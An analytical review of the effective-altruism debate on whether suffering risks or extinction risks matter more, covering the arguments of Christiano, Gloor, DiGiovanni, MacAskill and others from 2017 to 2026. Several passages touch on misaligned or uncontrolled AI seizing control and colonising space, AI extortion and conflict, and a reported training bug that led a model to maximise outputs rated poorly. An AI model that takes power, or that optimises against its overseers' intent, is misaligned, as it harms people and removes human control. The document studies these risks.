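The most detailed answer to cousin_it came from Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those estimates, s-risk work is the better choice only if an s-risk is more than 1,000 times as bad as extinction. If it is a million times as bad, s-risk work is a thousand times better, and Christiano agreed that anyone who really believed that figure should mostly work on s-risks. His two estimates were only guesses, but even if both are off by a fair amount, the choice still depends mainly on how much worse an s-risk is than extinction.

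Christiano didn't accept the figure of a million. One of his reasons, for which he cited a post by Tomasik, was that people can reach such numbers by averaging incorrectly. Suppose (with invented numbers) that two possibilities are equally likely. In the first, even the best futures are worth little, so extinction does 1 unit of harm and an s-risk does 2 million. In the second, happiness can be as intense as suffering and as easy to produce, so extinction does 2 million units of harm because of the happiness lost, and an s-risk also does 2 million. The s-risk is 2 million times as bad as extinction in the first case and equally bad in the second, so the average ratio is about a million. But the expected harm is 2 million units for the s-risk and about 1 million for extinction, so the s-risk is only twice as bad in expectation.

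Christiano put the chance that good things can be produced as efficiently as bad ones at more than 25%. At 25%, an s-risk in this example is about four times as bad as extinction, and by his estimates work to prevent extinction is about 250 times better than work to prevent s-risks. Even if Daniel was right that the two risks are about equally likely, it is still 2.5 times better.

The example assumes that we can measure both possibilities on one scale. If we instead set the badness of extinction at 1 unit in both cases, the s-risk has a badness of 2 million in the first and 1 in the second, so its expected badness is a million times that of extinction after all. Christiano's way of measuring seems right when the uncertainty is factual, for instance about how much happiness a given amount of energy can produce, because a tortured mind is equally bad either way. When the uncertainty is about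 which moral view is correct, there is no agreed common scale. So the argument removes one bad reason for accepting the million-to-one ratio but doesn't rule that ratio out, and it won't persuade someone who is sure that happiness can't make up for torture.

Christiano also doubted that most of the scenarios in the talk would lead to "optimized" suffering, meaning suffering produced deliberately and as efficiently as possible. An AI that runs sentient simulations to learn something will produce far less suffering than its resources allow. He thought conflict was the only pathway Daniel described that could plausibly lead to optimized suffering, though there might be others nobody had thought of. Gloor agreed that most of the suffering in the bad futures would be accidental and comparatively unoptimized, though still extremely bad by present standards. A commenter called tristanm thought even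 conflict was unlikely, because he expected one superintelligence to take control and have nobody left to fight. Sotala wasn't sure, and pointed out that humans are superintelligent compared with chimpanzees and still haven't ended up with a single ruler.

Christiano's best idea for a direct intervention was to make our civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, but he thought this much less urgent than alignment. Research into s-risks seemed better to him than any direct intervention then known, and probably worth some resources even for people who weigh happiness and suffering in the usual way. On this basis he proposed a compromise of the kind that the 2016 essay had called for but not described. He argued that if only people with suffering-focused views do this research, they have a strong reason to spread those views, which is bad for everyone who wants humanity to flourish in space.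 He therefore suggested that everyone spend a little time on s-risks and take the easy opportunities to reduce them, and that suffering-focused altruists do less that makes the world's destruction more likely. Sotala supported the compromise.

### Whether happiness can be as cheap as suffering

cousin_it's main reply to Christiano was that large amounts of what humans value are harder to produce than large amounts of what they hate. Pain is enough to make a future terrible, he argued, but pleasure alone doesn't make it good. He also said that he would refuse to create one box full of pleasure and another full of pain, even if each took the same resources.

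Carl Shulman, whom the essay thanks for his help, agreed that pain is easier to produce than pleasure today and gave an evolutionary reason. An animal that could easily stimulate its own pleasure would stop doing what keeps it alive, so evolution had to "hide the keys" to pleasure. For example, people get bored with play, food becomes less pleasant when we are full, and populations exposed to alcohol evolve some resistance to it. No animal tries to maximise its own pain, so pain needed no such protection. Shulman thought this difference would disappear once people had fine control over the nervous system, or over a digital version of it. They could then, he thought, create pleasures so intense that someone who had experienced both would accept a second of the worst pain in exchange for a second of the best pleasure.

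Shulman thought that never having felt such pleasures was no reason to discount them. People with pain asymbolia, for example, notice pain but don't suffer from it. Someone with the condition who expected a cure tomorrow would still have good reason to object to being tortured the day after. By the same reasoning, he said, we should count pleasures that our brains can't yet have. cousin_it conceded that we could build minds for whom pleasure and pain take the same resources to produce, but doubted that giving them the universe would fit human values. If we care less about such minds, the asymmetry between pleasure and pain returns.

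Althaus defended the asymmetry with an argument much like Sotala and Gloor's Anna Karenina principle. He argued that a very good future has to eliminate most pain, boredom, injustice, loneliness and death, whereas a single failure, such as sadistic programmers, a mistake in giving an AI its values, or a totalitarian regime, is enough to produce a terrible one. He added that even an untalented writer can invent a convincing dystopia, but hardly anyone can describe a utopia in detail.

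This doesn't contradict Shulman, because Althaus was talking about how likely good and bad futures are, and Shulman about how good or bad they could be. Wei Dai made the same distinction when he told cousin_it that something can be harder to achieve without being less valuable once achieved. The additional ingredients of a good human life might be complicated to specify but need hardly any matter or energy. Althaus's argument about probability has the same weakness as the Anna Karenina principle, since a single failure may also leave the universe empty.

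cousin_it thought the terrible failures lay close to success. He pictured the possible superintelligences as a flat plain, where the AI kills everyone without fuss, with a tall, thin peak where it fulfils human values. Around the peak was a far deeper pit of AIs that almost do. If we are more likely to land in the pit than on the peak, he would rather have the plain. Althaus liked the image, which is close to Gloor's worry about near misses. A commenter called Lumifer objected that someone who asks for chocolate ice cream and narrowly misses gets strawberry, not hot pepper extract. Another reader answered that in a computer program the difference between maximising a value and minimising it can be one minus sign. Both are right about some errors, and nobody in the thread had a way to estimate which kind an AI's makers would commit. cousin_it fell back on saying that even a 1% chance of a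 hellish future might balance a hundred good ones, which again depends on how bad the worst case is.

### Wei Dai's case for waiting

Wei Dai thought it too early to answer most of these questions. He wanted civilisation to keep going until we know much more about ethics and decision theory, and he expected a well-designed AI to be able to work on them without time pressure. If that AI found that our civilisation causes more suffering than it prevents, it could act appropriately, including by ending the civilisation. He had always assumed that such an AI would also try to stop suffering elsewhere in the universe, so he saw little difference between s-risk work and other work on existential risk. He granted that the field had perhaps grown large enough for some people to specialise.

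Christiano replied that this fails for someone committed to a suffering-focused view. He thought almost all s-risks arise because some civilisations hate suffering, which gives others a reason to threaten them with it. Someone who cares only about suffering therefore can't assume that another such civilisation, even a wise one, will help, and would prefer that the average civilisation did not exist. He agreed that someone with even modest doubts about their moral views could reasonably wait and see.

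Wei Dai found it just as plausible that civilisations that hate suffering reduce the total, and said he would wait even if suffering were all he cared about. In his first comment, Christiano had also guessed that mature civilisations of this kind reduce s-risks on balance. Christiano's reply therefore shows that someone focused on suffering can't simply leave the question for later, since working to prevent extinction already assumes an answer, but it doesn't establish that survival is bad on that view. Gloor also worried that whatever controls our civilisation may get the answer wrong if its makers made a mistake in something basic, such as its decision theory. Wei Dai's plan to wait is safe only if the people or machines who do the reflecting are competent and can still act on what they find.

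### What counts as suffering

In 2017, the main response on the EA Forum was a dispute about consciousness. Johnson (2017), in *Why I think the Foundational Research Institute should rethink its approach*, criticised FRI's functionalism, the view that consciousness is the sum of the functional properties of our brains. He argued that functionalism makes it impossible to define suffering in a way that could settle disagreements about it. His post of 20 July has 76 comments on the EA Forum, compared with one on Daniel's talk.

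Parts of the 2016 essay depend on a theory of consciousness, though it doesn't defend one. Suppose two people agree on every physical fact about an AI's worker programs but disagree about whether the programs suffer. If Johnson is right, functionalism gives them no way to settle the disagreement, so they can't tell whether a future full of such programs is an s-risk or estimate its ratio of happiness to suffering. The objection also counts against cousin_it's hope, expressed in the LessWrong thread, that we might prevent the worst futures all at once by working out what suffering is and telling an AI to avoid it.

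Johnson's objection is much weaker against scenarios with animals or detailed copies of human brains, where most people would recognise the suffering without a theory of consciousness. It also applies equally to happy programs, so it weakens optimistic forecasts as much as pessimistic ones. Johnson gave FRI a reason to work on consciousness before trying to count future minds, but his objection isn't evidence that s-risks are unlikely.

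People who agree on which minds suffer may still disagree about how to add up the suffering. In September, a commenter on Baumann's FAQ asked readers to compare seven billion people under horrendous torture with an unimaginably large number of people who each enjoy a lifetime of bliss apart from one pinprick. If only total suffering counts, the second world is worse, a conclusion the commenter thought crazy. The pinpricks would also count as an s-risk under the older definition Baumann quoted, which is based only on total suffering. Daniel's version avoids this because it requires the suffering to be severe.

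## How the claims about extinction risk and alignment changed from 2018 to 2026

In a 2018 post, last updated in 2021, Gloor worked out what the essay's argument meant for particular causes. He called a value system "downside-focused" if, given what we know about the world, it mainly recommends making bad futures less likely, and "upside-focused" if it mainly recommends bringing about very good ones. Because this depends on facts as well as values, someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight could still be downside-focused if very good futures were almost impossible to bring about. As a rough threshold, Gloor suggested that a view is downside-focused if it considers preventing extreme suffering 100 or maybe 1,000 times as important as creating the best possible happiness.

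He used an example to show how much the two kinds of view differ in practice. In it, 10% of futures carry on like the present, with all suffering confined to Earth, and another 10% fill space with misery. Turning every future of the first kind into a paradise would prevent far less suffering than cutting the chance of the second kind from 10% to 9%. By this reasoning, a downside-focused altruist should hope for utopia but not work on bringing it about.

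### Extinction without AI

Gloor separated AI from other extinction risks because they have different effects on space colonisation, which the essay's lottery comparison had left out. A misaligned AI that killed everyone would probably still colonise space, since matter and energy are useful for almost any goal. A pandemic or nuclear war would set technology back, and if nobody survived, Earth might never send anything into space.

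In that case, little suffering would be left to worry about from a downside-focused point of view. But Gloor thought most such catastrophes would leave survivors. After talking to researchers at FHI and elsewhere, he put the chance that a large biological or nuclear catastrophe would merely delay colonisation at about 80 to 93%. Because galaxies last for billions of years, the delay itself is much less important than whether the rebuilt civilisation would handle its technology better or worse than ours. Gloor thought worse was more likely, but he wasn't confident.

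On his figures, a small difference in the quality of the rebuilt civilisation would determine whether a catastrophe increases or reduces expected suffering. Suppose colonisation by our present civilisation would bring 100 units of expected suffering. If a catastrophe leaves an 80% chance of eventual colonisation, it increases expected suffering only if colonisation by the rebuilt civilisation would cause more than 125 units. If the chance is 93%, the threshold is about 108 units. So anyone who expects the survivors' descendants to cause over 25% more suffering than we would should want to prevent the catastrophe, even if they care only about suffering. Gloor tentatively leaned the other way, but nobody can estimate the quality of a rebuilt civilisation that precisely, and his numbers don't really support either conclusion.

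He also wrote that preventing all biological and nuclear catastrophes would make colonisation 10 to 20% more likely. This is right only if a catastrophe would otherwise be certain. If its probability is 10%, preventing it raises the chance of colonisation by at most two percentage points.

Gloor concluded that work on extinction risks other than AI is unpromising for downside-focused views and possibly negative. He was slightly more confident that work is negative on these views if it only makes rebuilding after a collapse more likely. Still, his rule was that downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risk and should look for more cooperative ways to reduce suffering. Because hardly anyone favors extinction and many people strongly oppose it, he saw efforts to prevent it as part of a fair compromise. In return, he wanted the other side to offset some of the expected harm by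 supporting targeted work on s-risks, for example in AI. This exchange is closer to a bargain than anything in the 2016 essay. DiGiovanni, who defended the same rule in 2021, added that trying to bring about extinction would discredit the cause of reducing suffering and might cause other catastrophes instead.

### Whether survival is good in expectation

*The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* (Brauner and Grosse-Holz, 2018), published that December, made the main case for the other side. It argued that even people who worry about suffering have reasons to want humanity to survive. Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that future agents will want some of what we would want after careful reflection and many things we don't care about, but very little that is the exact opposite of what we want. Powerful agents will therefore put far more effort into creating good things than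 bad ones. They will also cause suffering as a by-product, but Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect this to matter less, because a mind built to do a job will probably feel much less than a mind built for bliss with the same resources.

This is a good argument for someone who thinks the bliss makes up for the by-products, but a weak one for anyone else. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept that colonisation may look bad from strongly suffering-focused views, and they have other arguments for people who hold those views.

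One argument is that the universe may already contain suffering that only a surviving civilisation could relieve. In what they called "wild guesses", they gave a 20% chance that, with more knowledge and reflection, we would find the universe already full of beings or things we care about. They assumed that future agents would then spend a quarter of their altruistic resources on relieving what is bad in it, and that altruistic spending would be 40 times as large as spending meant to do harm. Harm then takes 1/40, or 2.5%, of the total, and relief takes 0.2 × 0.25 × 39/40, or about 5%. On these numbers, survivors would prevent about twice as much suffering as they create.

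DiGiovanni's 2021 reply accepted everything except the ratio of 40 to 1. He argued that agents who spread through space will probably have a strong drive to multiply life, and that even their attempts to help could increase suffering. He thought 10 to 1 was the most anyone could justify. At that ratio, harm takes 10% and relief only 4.5%. The answer changes at about 20 to 1, and there is no evidence to show whether the true ratio is higher or lower. A more basic problem is that the estimate counts only suffering that someone creates on purpose. It leaves out the worker programs and simulations that Althaus and Gloor worried about, because their suffering would be a by-product.

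Another argument is that somebody else may colonise space if we don't. Other animals on Earth might evolve a technological civilisation, or aliens might arrive, and Brauner and Grosse-Holz expect their values to be further from ours. Let *p* be the probability that others colonise space after we go extinct. According to DiGiovanni, someone who thinks our own colonisation would be bad should see survival as the lesser evil only if colonisation by others would be more than 1/*p* times as bad as ours. If *p* is one half, their colonisation must be more than twice as bad as ours. DiGiovanni saw no solid reason to believe it would be that much worse, since we have only one example of a species that might colonise space. Any successors on Earth would also start millions of years later and reach less of the universe.

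Brauner and Grosse-Holz added that work to prevent extinction also prevents lesser catastrophes, which might worsen values and make arms races more likely. They estimated that preventing these catastrophes adds about half as much long-term benefit as preventing extinction itself. DiGiovanni agreed that peace and coordination are valuable, but thought people who want them should usually work on them directly.

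DiGiovanni also defended the moral views that cast doubt on whether human survival is good. If enough happiness can make up for any suffering, then for any world of wonderful lives there is a better one that contains a huge number of people in pure agony, plus a vast population whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this the Very Repugnant Conclusion. Giving suffering a hundred times the weight of happiness doesn't avoid it, because a hundred times as many barely good lives would make up for the difference. Avoiding it requires holding that some suffering can't be outweighed, or rejecting the simple addition of happiness and suffering in some other way. But all known theories of this kind have some implausible consequence, and DiGiovanni's more modest claim was that we should be very uncertain between them.

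The two sides agreed that survival does little to reduce s-risks by keeping humanity's options open. Gloor argued that descendants wise enough to call off colonisation would avoid most s-risks anyway, so the option protects us only where we need it least. Brauner and Grosse-Holz illustrated this with made-up numbers, in which a suffering-focused view values a future run by indifferent agents at −100 and one run by good agents at −10. If the good agents can call off colonisation, the −10 becomes 0, but the −100 does not change.

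The remaining disagreement about pandemics and nuclear war is smaller than it looks. Brauner and Grosse-Holz concluded that targeted work on extinction risk is "somewhat unexciting or neutral" under the most sceptical moral view they could construct, while Gloor called such work unpromising and possibly negative. DiGiovanni denied only that its value is robustly positive. In *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, Pettigrew (2022) described the general difficulty, which is that anyone who tries to bring about a long, happy future may make it long without making it happy.

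### Near misses, and whether alignment is enough

Gloor was more favourable to AI alignment, because a misaligned AI would colonise space too. An AI that shared human concern for suffering might still run simulations and worker programs, but it would accept some loss of efficiency to make them suffer less. He still worried that progress on alignment would also make near misses more common. Gloor thought most near misses would contain no more suffering than an AI with random goals, but that a few might be much worse, which could cancel out the benefit for someone who mainly cares about suffering.

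He now considered more kinds of near miss than in 2016. The makers of an AI might lock in too narrow an idea of which minds can suffer. The AI might then fill space with nature simulations because people find nature beautiful, or with computer games whose characters are sentient. Rivals could target even a perfectly aligned AI for extortion.

DiGiovanni's 2023 guide for CLR describes a real but small near miss. OpenAI meant to train a language model to avoid outputs that people rated poorly, but because of a bug the model learned to produce as many of them as possible. A LessWrong reader had imagined a very similar mistake, a misplaced minus sign, in 2017. The OpenAI case shows that such mistakes happen, but it falls far short of showing that one could go uncaught in a system powerful enough to run the future.

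Gloor concluded that alignment work is roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if researchers focus little on the worst failures, and strongly positive if they focus on them a lot. He recommended building AI systems that people can correct, and perhaps starting with a limited system that prevents arms races while people think about what to do next. He thought early systems should not try to capture human values in full. He also considered AI policy especially valuable. Much of this would appeal to anyone working on alignment, which makes cooperation easy but also means other people may do the work anyway.

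DiGiovanni is more sceptical in the CLR guide, writing that solving alignment seems neither sufficient nor necessary for preventing s-risks from AI. An AI that does what its users want could still serve a sadistic dictator, or a society that doesn't care about digital minds. Alignment may also be unnecessary, because rough control over a few of the AI's preferences might be enough. For example, training might accidentally reward a willingness to harm others, much as evolution produced spite in humans. Developers who prevented that would remove one source of astronomical suffering, even if they failed to give the AI human values.

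DiGiovanni adds that alignment work is unlikely to be robustly positive for reducing s-risks. This goes further than the 2016 essay, which saw alignment as partly helpful. His claim doesn't imply that alignment work is harmful, and he also lists benefits. An uncontrolled AI might be especially willing to start destructive conflicts, and people who keep control have more time to think before anyone settles space. In 2021 he had very tentatively thought it plausible that an unaligned AI would cause slightly less suffering in space than humans would. If so, Gloor's main reason for favouring alignment no longer holds.

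### Survival or quality: the debate in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, the choice between making survival more likely and making the future better had become a standard topic in effective altruism, and the EA Forum held a debate week on it that March. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), the commenter zdgroff thought the value of the future was positive but not robustly so, and that improving the future was the safer choice if it could be done. Another, alene, wanted effective altruists to focus on making sure the future isn't full of suffering.

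*Beyond Existential Risk*, a paper published by the research group Forethought in January 2026, makes the most systematic case for focusing on the quality of the future. It argues against maxipok, Bostrom's rule to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe. The rule makes sense if nearly all futures are either close to worthless or close to the best possible, because then little is left to improve once we avoid catastrophe. The paper argues that the value of futures probably varies much more continuously. For instance, different groups may divide up space, and some may use their shares well while others use them badly.

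In one of its examples, a world government would cut this century's risk of extinction from 1% to zero, but would also make the future 5% less valuable for good. If a future without the government is worth 100, its expected value is 99, and with the government it is 95. Maxipok recommends the government anyway. The paper splits the effect of any action into two parts:

(*P*ₓ − *P*_b)*K*_b + *P*ₓ(*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

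Here *P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if we avoid it. The subscript *x* stands for the action and *b* for wasting the same time or money instead. The first part measures the change in the chance of catastrophe, and the second part measures the change in how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. For the world government, the two parts are +1 and −5.

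Althaus and Gloor had also complained that too many people asked only whether humanity would survive. But their essay started from different moral premises. It was mainly about preventing misery, while Forethought's paper is mostly about good futures that fall short of much better ones. The paper's formula reflects this difference by giving every existential catastrophe a value of zero. If worst-case AI safety made a misaligned AI less likely to create suffering, but didn't make misalignment less likely, neither part of the formula would change, because humanity would lose control either way. A suffering-focused person might consider this the most important improvement available.

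The paper does discuss hellish futures elsewhere, when it considers the view that the world can only get so good and that a modest utopia is already close to the maximum. It argues that badness has no such limit, since making a hell ten times larger seems to make it about ten times worse. With roughly 10^22 star systems within reach, even a one in 10^22 chance that someone fills them all with suffering would then make survival bad in expectation. The paper treats this as a problem for defending maxipok by putting a limit on goodness, but a suffering-focused reader could accept that survival is bad in expectation. The paper also suggests, much as Shulman did in 2017, that other beings might feel joy as intense as the worst misery, which would make the two easier to trade off.

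Knutsson points out that a measure against extinction may increase the risk of astronomical suffering. This is a reason to be wary of combining everything into a single expected value like this, since that value can rise even when astronomical suffering becomes more likely. Someone who thinks it wrong to expose some beings to torment for the benefit of others would want to see the effects on extinction risk and on suffering separately.

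*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, May 2026) described a change in what longtermists (people who give priority to the far future) work on. Hutchinson recalled that ten years earlier they mostly worried about events that would kill everyone, whereas now they more often worry about dangers such as a small group using AI to seize extreme power. She gave several possible reasons: alignment looks more promising than some people expected, AI has advanced slowly enough for ambitious people to make plans to control it, and American politics seems less able to restrain them. She also suspected that the change was partly social, because a wider public finds concentrated power easier to believe in than extinction.

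None of these changes means that people adopted the essay's view. When a commenter, Matthew Rendall, suggested that growing attention to s-risks might explain the trend, Hutchinson replied that the best arguments for s-risks seemed to be about misaligned AI, so they wouldn't explain a shift in concern from misaligned AI to humans in power. Hutchinson's reply leaves out a pathway in the CLR guide, in which a sadistic or vengeful ruler gets hold of advanced technology. Work on concentrated power might therefore reduce s-risks even if it is done for other reasons.

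The philosopher William MacAskill commented under Hutchinson's post that AI safety is about who guides the future rather than whether there is one. He thought that in nearly every case where AI disempowers humanity, AI still spreads to the stars, and the human species usually survives too. He also thought that if a pandemic killed everyone, another technological species would probably evolve on Earth. He estimated a chance of under 1% that an event by 2100 would stop Earth-originating life from ever spreading to the stars, and a chance of over 50% that one would meaningfully affect the long-term value of that life.

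MacAskill takes Gloor's 2018 distinction further, though his values are much more optimistic. If he is right, preventing extinction makes little difference to whether life from Earth colonises space. That gives optimists less reason to make survival their main cause and pessimists less reason to fear it. Both should then care more about what the colonisers will be like. But his figures are personal estimates, and another commenter asked whether he had allowed for new technologies that make it easier to destroy the world.

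MacAskill also reported a survey from a meeting in February 2026. Respondents ranked AI-enabled concentration of power first, misaligned AI second and biological risks fifth, and the ranking had no separate entry for s-risks. The survey is weak evidence about longtermists in general, because only 16 people answered and MacAskill warned that they may not have been typical even of those present.

### Neglect, tractability and the limits of prediction

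The essay's claim that FRI was the only organisation focused mainly on s-risks is out of date. The Center for Reducing Suffering publishes Baumann's work on them, and according to DiGiovanni's guide, the Cooperative AI Foundation, like CLR, works on preventing conflict between AI systems. Such conflict is one of the more likely causes of deliberate suffering, though people can also want to prevent it for other reasons. DiGiovanni still described s-risks as very neglected in 2023, and they probably still are compared with alignment, which far more people work on now than in 2016.

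Work on reducing astronomical suffering has become more specific since Christiano judged the available interventions much less effective than work on reducing extinction risk. One of CLR's two current agendas is about how to avoid spiteful or otherwise dangerous model personas, the characters that language models acquire in training. The other is about safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how AI systems bargain that leave every party at least as well off as it would have been without them. For example, two AIs might agree in advance that any threat between them will be aimed at something harmless, so that nobody suffers if bargaining fails.

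Research on personas and bargaining is a better candidate for the essay's "low-hanging fruits" than the backup goals of 2016, because researchers can study personas in existing models and analyse bargaining mathematically. But a milder persona in today's models may not last through later training, and an agreement about threats only helps if powerful AIs adopt it. Tractability therefore depends partly on whether anyone can predict effects so far ahead, and CLR's own researchers have doubts about this.

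DiGiovanni calls the problem cluelessness. An action taken now has countless later effects, and the ones we can't foresee may outweigh the ones we can. He suggests two ways around it. We can look for states the world might soon enter and stay in for a very long time, such as control by an AI with fixed goals, and try to steer toward the less dangerous ones. Or we can leave future people better able to deal with s-risks once they know more. Neither removes the difficulty, since we still have to judge which states are less dangerous and which abilities future people would use well.

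Hutchinson has a similar worry about all long-term work, which is that the effects of most attempts to change the distant future fade within years or centuries. Dictatorships, for instance, have often ended when the dictator died. *Beyond Existential Risk* replies that advanced AI could change this, because a digital ruler can copy itself and check its current goals against a stored original. Settlers might also be able to defend a star system against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space could last. According to the paper, a permanent lock-in of this kind is at least as likely this century as extinction. Hutchinson finds that plausible, but notes that new technology has also upset established powers. Preventing extinction isn't guaranteed to have lasting effects either, because humanity might die out a few decades later.

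A contribution to a permanent change can have only a temporary effect. Vasco Grilo, another commenter on Hutchinson's post, gave the example of the European Union's ban on battery cages for hens. Even if the ban lasts forever, a campaigner who helped to pass it brought the change forward by only perhaps three to ten years if the cages would have gone anyway. The same could be true of work on s-risks. If AI developers would eventually have learned to avoid spiteful models, people who start on the problem now only save time. That time could still matter enormously if an AI with fixed goals would otherwise take control before the developers had learned.
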